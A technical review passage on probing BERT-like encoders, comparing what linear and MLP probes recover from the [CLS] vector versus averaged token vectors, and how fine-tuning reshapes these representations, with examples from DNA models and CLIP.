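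We can call information missing from a vector if no probe trained on a realistic number of labelled examples extracts a useful amount of it. Taken literally, "missing" would apply to hardly any information, because different sentences almost certainly have different final [CLS] vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves a result of this kind for the last-token state of language models, and also proves that training preserves it. The proof doesn't cover BERT's [CLS], but it is a good reason to prefer the practical definition.

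### Why BERT may not gather it

Next-sentence prediction does little to train BERT to gather details at [CLS]. Gao and Callan (2021) argue in *Condenser* that BERT's attention is therefore poorly arranged for summarising a text. They draw on a 2019 analysis by Clark and colleagues, who found that in most middle layers [CLS] attends to much the same things as an ordinary token, while other tokens do not attend to it. [CLS] attends broadly to the whole text only in layers near the top. Gao and Callan call it "dormant" in the middle layers.

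They tested the idea by changing the pretraining. During extra training, they attached a small network that predicts masked words from two inputs: the token vectors from layer 6 and the [CLS] vector from layer 12. Anything that layers 7 to 12 work out about the text can reach this network only through [CLS], so training rewards BERT for collecting it there. Gao and Callan then removed the network, which left an encoder with the same architecture as BERT, and fine-tuned both encoders on the same tasks:

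| Task | Labelled examples | BERT | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B), correlation | 500 | 68.6 | 76.6 |
| | all (about 6,000) | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding a passage that answers a question, % in top 20 | 1,000 | 66.6 | 72.7 |
| | all (about 60,000) | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| Whether sentences share a Wikipedia section, % correct | 1,000 | 72 | 73 |
| | all (about 1.8 million) | 80 | 80 |

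Condenser's lead is largest when labels are scarce, as one would expect if BERT has to learn to collect information in [CLS] during fine-tuning. The two encoders are almost equal on the Wikipedia task, which closely resembles BERT's next-sentence prediction objective. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Condenser also had eight more passes over BERT's pretraining text. All the scores come from fine-tuned encoders, so they don't show how much a probe could recover from a frozen Condenser vector.

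"Dormant" is too strong a word for some properties. Using only [CLS], Liu and Wu could distinguish clause constructions with over 90% accuracy from layer 2 onwards, although some of the answers could be guessed from individual words. Comparing [CLS] with the other tokens layer by layer shows more precisely what information reaches it and at which layer.

### What the other tokens hold

In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained classifiers on the average of BERT's token vectors, excluding [CLS], and reported the difference between their score and the [CLS] score at every layer. The table gives both scores in percent for three of their tasks, where chance is 50%.

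| Layer | Swapped words: [CLS] | Average | Swapped clauses: [CLS] | Average | Tense: [CLS] | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 57 | 53 | 55 | 82 | 87 |
| 3 | 65 | 84 | 58 | 60 | 86 | 88 |
| 6 | 82 | 90 | 69 | 71 | 90 | 89 |
| 9 | 87 | 91 | 78 | 76 | 89 | 89 |
| 12 | 87 | 89 | 75 | 72 | 89 | 89 |

Information about tense reaches [CLS] almost immediately, but word order takes much longer. A probe on the average of the token vectors detects swapped words with 84% accuracy by layer 3, while a probe on [CLS] doesn't reach that accuracy until layer 8. For several layers, the other tokens therefore hold information about word order that hasn't yet reached [CLS]. By the final layer the gap is only two points, so information held only in the other tokens explains very little of what a probe on the final [CLS] vector misses on this task. It explains more for the number of the object,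 where the probe scores 78% on [CLS] and 83% on the average.

To find out which tokens matter, Mohebbi and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to the classifier's correct answers. They took the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the averaged vector, and multiplied it by the token's own vector:

$$\text{score}(h_i) = \frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}} \cdot h_i$$

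For tense, the highest-scoring tokens were verb endings that BERT's tokenizer splits off, such as "ed" and "s". For object number, they were articles and the plural "s", and for sentence length, the full stop and the [SEP] marker at the end. When two neighbouring words were swapped, the classifier relied mostly on those two words.

"The glass broke and I cut myself" makes more sense than "I cut myself and the glass broke", though the words and grammar are the same. Swapping clauses this way noticeably changed BERT's vector for "and" or "but" and hardly changed the vectors for other tokens. This measurement needs no classifier, so the result can't be an artefact of training one.

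If one of $T$ token vectors changes by $\delta$, the average changes by only $\delta/T$, which is a twentieth of the original change in a 20-token sentence. A linear probe can compensate with larger weights, but these also magnify irrelevant variation among the other 19 tokens. [CLS] can do better if an attention head gives "and" a weight well above 1/20. That may be why [CLS] beats the average on swapped clauses in the upper layers, as it narrowly did in Nastase and Merlo's tests of multilingual BERT. Mean pooling scored highest in every row of Ma and colleagues' comparison, but those results were averaged over layers and over groups of tasks, which can hide exceptions like this one.

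Some low scores come from wrong labels, which no choice of probe or token can fix. Mohebbi and colleagues excluded the subject-number task because many of its labels are wrong. For example, the data marks the subject of "Justus was an unusual man" as plural, apparently because the name ends in "s".

### The clearest case: RoBERTa's first token

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence that an encoder can leave information outside its first token, in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They trained logistic regressions on the first-token vector and on the average of all token vectors, for every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT that shares its weights across layers). The three tasks were detecting swapped words, detecting swapped clauses, and detecting a noun or verb that had been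 replaced with a random one.

Mean pooling generally did better than the first token alone. On swapped clauses, RoBERTa's first token did much worse than BERT's or ALBERT's [CLS], yet RoBERTa's averaged vectors gave the best results of all three models. A linear probe could therefore find the information in RoBERTa's averaged vectors but not in its first token.

Mosbach and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. BERT and ALBERT both had a sentence-level task, but RoBERTa had only masked-word prediction, so nothing trained its first token to summarise. This explanation is plausible and fits the frozen RoBERTa's score of 0.0 on CoLA in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But RoBERTa also had more data and longer training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing task. Mosbach and colleagues also trained only linear probes, and RoBERTa's first token could hold the order of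 the clauses in a nonlinear form. Testing this would require training an MLP on the same vectors.

Some image encoders learn by reconstructing hidden patches of a picture, much as BERT reconstructs masked words. According to *Beyond [cls]* (2024), their summary token has a similar problem: it doesn't properly collect high-level information from the relevant patches. The paper tests this by replacing the token with a learned weighted sum of the frozen patch vectors. If the sum works better, the patches must hold information that the summary token didn't capture.

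*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes a family of such methods, called attentive probing, and notes that ordinary linear probes understate the quality of encoders of this kind. The same approach would work on BERT's tokens and could give "and" a high weight, which mean pooling can't do. However, the weights depend on the input, so an attentive probe isn't linear in the token vectors. Part of any gain over a linear probe on [CLS] could therefore come from the more flexible probe.

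### What fine-tuning does to [CLS]

If information lies in other tokens, fine-tuning should be able to move it to [CLS]. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on CoLA's acceptability judgements, then froze them again and repeated the test for swapped words. The table shows the average change in linear-probe accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in points:

| Encoder | First token | Mean pooling |
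|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA seems mostly to have brought [CLS] up to the level of the other tokens. The averaged vectors barely improved, though they should have if CoLA had taught BERT a lot about word order. The improved [CLS] vectors were hardly ever better than averaged vectors from the encoder before fine-tuning. The 4.73 points are also close to the average of 4.8 points by which averaging beat [CLS] in the same layers in Mohebbi and colleagues' tests, which used a slightly different version of BERT.

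Mosbach and colleagues also measured how widely RoBERTa's first token spreads its attention, using the entropy of its attention weights, which is highest when every token gets an equal share. After fine-tuning on CoLA through the first token, the entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. When they fine-tuned through the averaged vectors instead, it changed little and even fell in the last layer. The wider attention is what one would expect if the first token had started to collect useful information, but it doesn't prove that it did.

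Fine-tuning can also lower a probe's score. After BERT was fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, a word-order probe scored 4.63 points lower on [CLS] and 3.24 points lower with mean pooling. Mosbach and colleagues say they can't tell whether fine-tuning removed the word-order information or only made it linearly inseparable. An MLP probe on the same vectors would be the obvious next test.

Training tends to concentrate label information at whichever position feeds the classifier. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) studies an encoder fine-tuned to detect dementia by predicting the diagnosis at a [MASK] token in a prompt. After fine-tuning, a probe for the diagnosis had a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the [MASK] vector and 0.755 on the [CLS] vector. With shuffled labels, both scores fell to about 0.47. The [CLS] vector therefore still held most of the diagnostic information, even though it was not used to produce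 the output.

With enough labels, fine-tuning usually makes a separate pooling method unnecessary. *MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) took the element-wise maximum of each token's vectors over BERT's top three layers, let [CLS] attend once more to all the resulting token vectors, and fine-tuned the whole model. The average GLUE score rose from 79.63 to 80.88. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MRPC and 2.6 on RTE, which have few training examples, but fell slightly on MNLI and stayed the same on QQP, which have hundreds of thousands.

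Even the average gain is inflated, because more than a third of it comes from WNLI, a tiny task about what pronouns refer to. Accuracy on WNLI rose from 49.8% to 55.4%, a difference of four of the 71 development examples, and is still below the 56.3% that always giving the more common answer would score. Without WNLI, the average gain is about 0.85 points. Both models were fine-tuned, so we can't tell from this result how much pooling would help a probe on frozen vectors.

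### How the labels move

Fine-tuning also changes how the [CLS] vectors are arranged. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped training vectors into single-label clusters, as in their earlier work. Four of their five tasks concern words. The fifth, TREC-50, sorts questions into 50 types and uses the [CLS] vector. They also trained probes with two hidden layers before and after fine-tuning:

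| Model | Numbers per vector | Clusters, frozen | Clusters, fine-tuned | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 399 | 51 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| BERT-mini | 256 | 127 | 52 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| BERT-small | 512 | 113 | 51 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| BERT-medium | 512 | 110 | 52 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 162 | 51 | 85.2 | 90.4 |

The task has 50 labels, so if the vectors formed 50 clusters, one per label, a linear classifier could fit the training data perfectly. The base model's frozen [CLS] vectors needed 162 clusters, so many question types were split between separate regions. Fine-tuning merged these regions almost completely. The training labels were still not quite linearly separable, but they would have been far easier for a linear classifier to separate.

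Fine-tuning seems to have changed more than the shape of the boundaries. The probe was nonlinear before and after fine-tuning, so it could already draw curved boundaries around scattered regions, yet its accuracy on BERT-base rose five points. Fine-tuning may have brought more information to [CLS], or it may have arranged the existing information so that the probe could learn it from fewer examples. The score of 85.2% before fine-tuning shows that the frozen [CLS] vector holds most of what is needed to sort questions into 50 types. Zhou and Srikumar didn't publish a linear probe's accuracy for comparison.

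On the word-level tasks, a linear classifier could already separate the training labels in BERT-base's frozen vectors, but fine-tuning pushed the labels further apart. Fine-tuning on preposition function increased the distance from each of the 40 labels to its nearest neighbour and raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which treats all prepositions alike, shrank all 40 distances and lowered accuracy on preposition function to 83.2%. Fine-tuning still preserved some of the frozen arrangement, since the distances between labels before and after it had a correlation above 0.5 on each word-level task, even in the higher layers.

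### Why a fine-tuned score doesn't describe the frozen vector

It's tempting to reason that if fine-tuned BERT predicts a label from [CLS], the frozen vector must have held that label in some form. This doesn't follow. Write $\theta$ for BERT's pretrained weights and $\theta'$ for its weights after fine-tuning. For a sentence $x$, the two [CLS] vectors are

$$h = f_{\theta}(x), \qquad h' = f_{\theta'}(x)$$

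The fine-tuned encoder computes $h'$ from the sentence, not from $h$. It uses different attention weights and can capture information that the frozen encoder left in other tokens or never computed. An MLP probe receives only $h$, so its success on new sentences shows that $h$ contained information about the label.

The [CLS] vector at layer 0 is an extreme example. It is the same for every input, so no probe on it can succeed. The fine-tuned encoder that starts from it still reaches 92.7% on SST-2, because the layers above also receive the words.

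Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, showed how much training on the labels can achieve by itself. They replaced BERT's pretrained weights with random ones and fine-tuned the result on seven GLUE tasks:

| Task | Random weights, fine-tuned | Pretrained weights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| MNLI | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| QNLI | 49.5 | 84.4 |
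| RTE | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| STS-B | 2.9 | 82.7 |

An encoder with no pretraining learned to classify sentiment with 80.5% accuracy, so a fine-tuned score in the eighties isn't evidence of what pretraining put into [CLS]. Encoders without pretraining performed poorly on QNLI and STS-B, so the pretrained weights clearly helped on those tasks. But we can't tell from the scores whether the benefit came from information in the frozen [CLS] vector, information in the other tokens, or only a better starting point for learning.

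The same paper lists scores for pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. Rogers and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that randomly initialized BERT, once fine-tuned, sometimes matches or beats frozen pretrained BERT. Those frozen scores aren't usable as probe results. They include 49.1% on SST-2 and 31.7% on MNLI, which are no better than guessing and far below Lee and colleagues' frozen scores, most likely because nobody had trained the output layer.

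### Splice sites in DNA models

Two studies from 2026 report large losses in other kinds of encoder and test several remedies. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) probed models that process DNA the way BERT processes text. They trained linear and MLP probes on the frozen vectors with several kinds of pooling and reported "recovery", the best score as a percentage of the fine-tuned score.

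Recovery was 95–100% for promoters, the DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. For splice sites, where the cell cuts and rejoins the gene's RNA copy, the models' averages ranged from 60% to 88%. Datta and colleagues explain that promoters often have a recognisable overall composition, whereas a splice site depends on the exact position of particular letters, a detail that a single vector for the whole sequence can easily lose.

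The percentages need some care because recovery isn't corrected for guessing and most of the fine-tuned scores come from other publications. Random guessing on a balanced two-way task would score about 50, which is 53% of a fine-tuned score of 95. The 60% is also doubtful because the paper gives two scores for the same model on one of the three splice tasks, 0.475 and 0.736. With the higher score, that model's average would be about 69%.

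Datta and colleagues made a more convincing comparison, under matched conditions. They tested DNABERT-2, a BERT-type encoder, with and without fine-tuning, using the same data, mean pooling and MLP. It scored 94.8 frozen and 97.2 fine-tuned on the combined promoter task, but 49.6 frozen and 95.3 fine-tuned on the combined splice task. The DNA sequence therefore contains nearly everything needed to find splice sites, but an MLP on the averaged frozen vectors recovers little of it.

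It is less clear where the rest went. In the Nucleotide Transformer, another of the models, F1 on the splice task was 0.527 at layer 20 and about 0.52 at the final layer (24), a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Averaging only the five token vectors with the largest norms made predictions 1.24 times as sensitive to single-letter mutations as averaging all of them, but didn't close the gap.

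Datta and colleagues conclude that the local signal is "partially present" but not always accessible through the final pooled vectors. They didn't try probes with learned attention or on individual tokens, so the frozen tokens may hold much more information than these scores show.

### Spatial relations in CLIP

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP's text encoder summarises a caption at its last token, [EOS]. Unlike BERT's [CLS], this token is trained directly to summarise, since CLIP compares its vector with the picture.

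They trained a probe to predict which of 16 spatial relations, such as "on", a caption contained. Then they changed the relation, so that "A cup is on a table" became "A cup is beneath a table", and counted how often the probe predicted the new one. The scores below are accuracy minus chance, so the maximum is 0.938. All are for linear probes, averaged over five data splits.

| Input to the probe | Spatial relation | Colour |
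|---|---|---|
| [EOS] vector | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| Average of all token vectors | 0.093 | 0.309 |
| Counts of the words in the caption | 0.372 | 0.332 |
| Vectors of the edited word or phrase itself | 0.930 | 0.917 |

A probe can recover colour from the [EOS] vector almost as well as from word counts, but it mostly fails to recover spatial relations. The near-perfect scores in the last row show only that CLIP's vector for "beneath" identifies the word "beneath". Even word counts score far below the maximum, because a caption contains up to five sentences and the input doesn't indicate which relation the label refers to.

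Garg and Shani then replaced the linear probe with an MLP. On one of the five splits, the score at [EOS] rose from 0.066 to 0.086, a gain of about five of the 242 test captions. They conclude that the relation is "lost in [EOS], not hidden in a non-linear code", though they acknowledge that a low score can't exclude a nonlinear encoding.

The MLP's failure on [EOS] is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the MLP was evidently hard to train on about 1,200 captions. Even on the word counts, which plainly contain the relation, it scored only 0.218, while the linear probe scored 0.359. At layer 2, however, the MLP scored 0.214 on [EOS] and the linear probe only 0.045. This advantage was gone by layer 10. The early [EOS] vectors held spatial information in a nonlinear form, and the later layers either discarded it or changed it into a form that neither probe could use.

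The length of the captions explains part of the loss. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the linear score at [EOS] rose to 0.487, compared with 0.702 for the average and 0.938 for the word counts. A summary vector may lose a detail in a long text that it would keep in a short one, so a [CLS] score for single sentences may not apply to paragraphs.

### Telling the explanations apart

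The most convincing evidence that information never reached [CLS] would combine four results on the same sentences and labels: a linear probe and an MLP both fail on [CLS], a linear probe succeeds on the other tokens, and the same MLP succeeds on a vector known to contain the label. The last result would help rule out the possibility that the MLP failed on [CLS] because it trained badly, as CLIP's may have. Mosbach and colleagues report the two linear results for swapped clauses in RoBERTa, but the two MLP results are still missing.

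The table lists four changes a researcher can make after a linear probe scores low on the frozen final [CLS] vector. It assumes the usual controls on probe capacity and training.

| Change | If the score rises clearly | If it stays low | What neither result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer probe (an MLP on the same vectors) | [CLS] holds the information in a nonlinear form | The information may be missing, or the MLP may have trained badly | Whether other tokens hold more |
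| Other pooling (a linear probe on averaged or selected tokens) | Other tokens hold the information in a linear form | BERT may not have computed it, or averaging may have diluted it | Whether [CLS] also holds it in a nonlinear form |
| Earlier layer (a linear probe on a lower [CLS] vector) | [CLS] held the information in a linear form lower down | [CLS] probably never held it in a linear form | Whether the final vector has lost the information or holds it in a nonlinear form |
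| Fine-tuning (further training of BERT on the label) | The text contains the information, and BERT can learn to bring it to [CLS] | There may be too few labels, or too many wrong ones | Whether the frozen [CLS] vector held the information |
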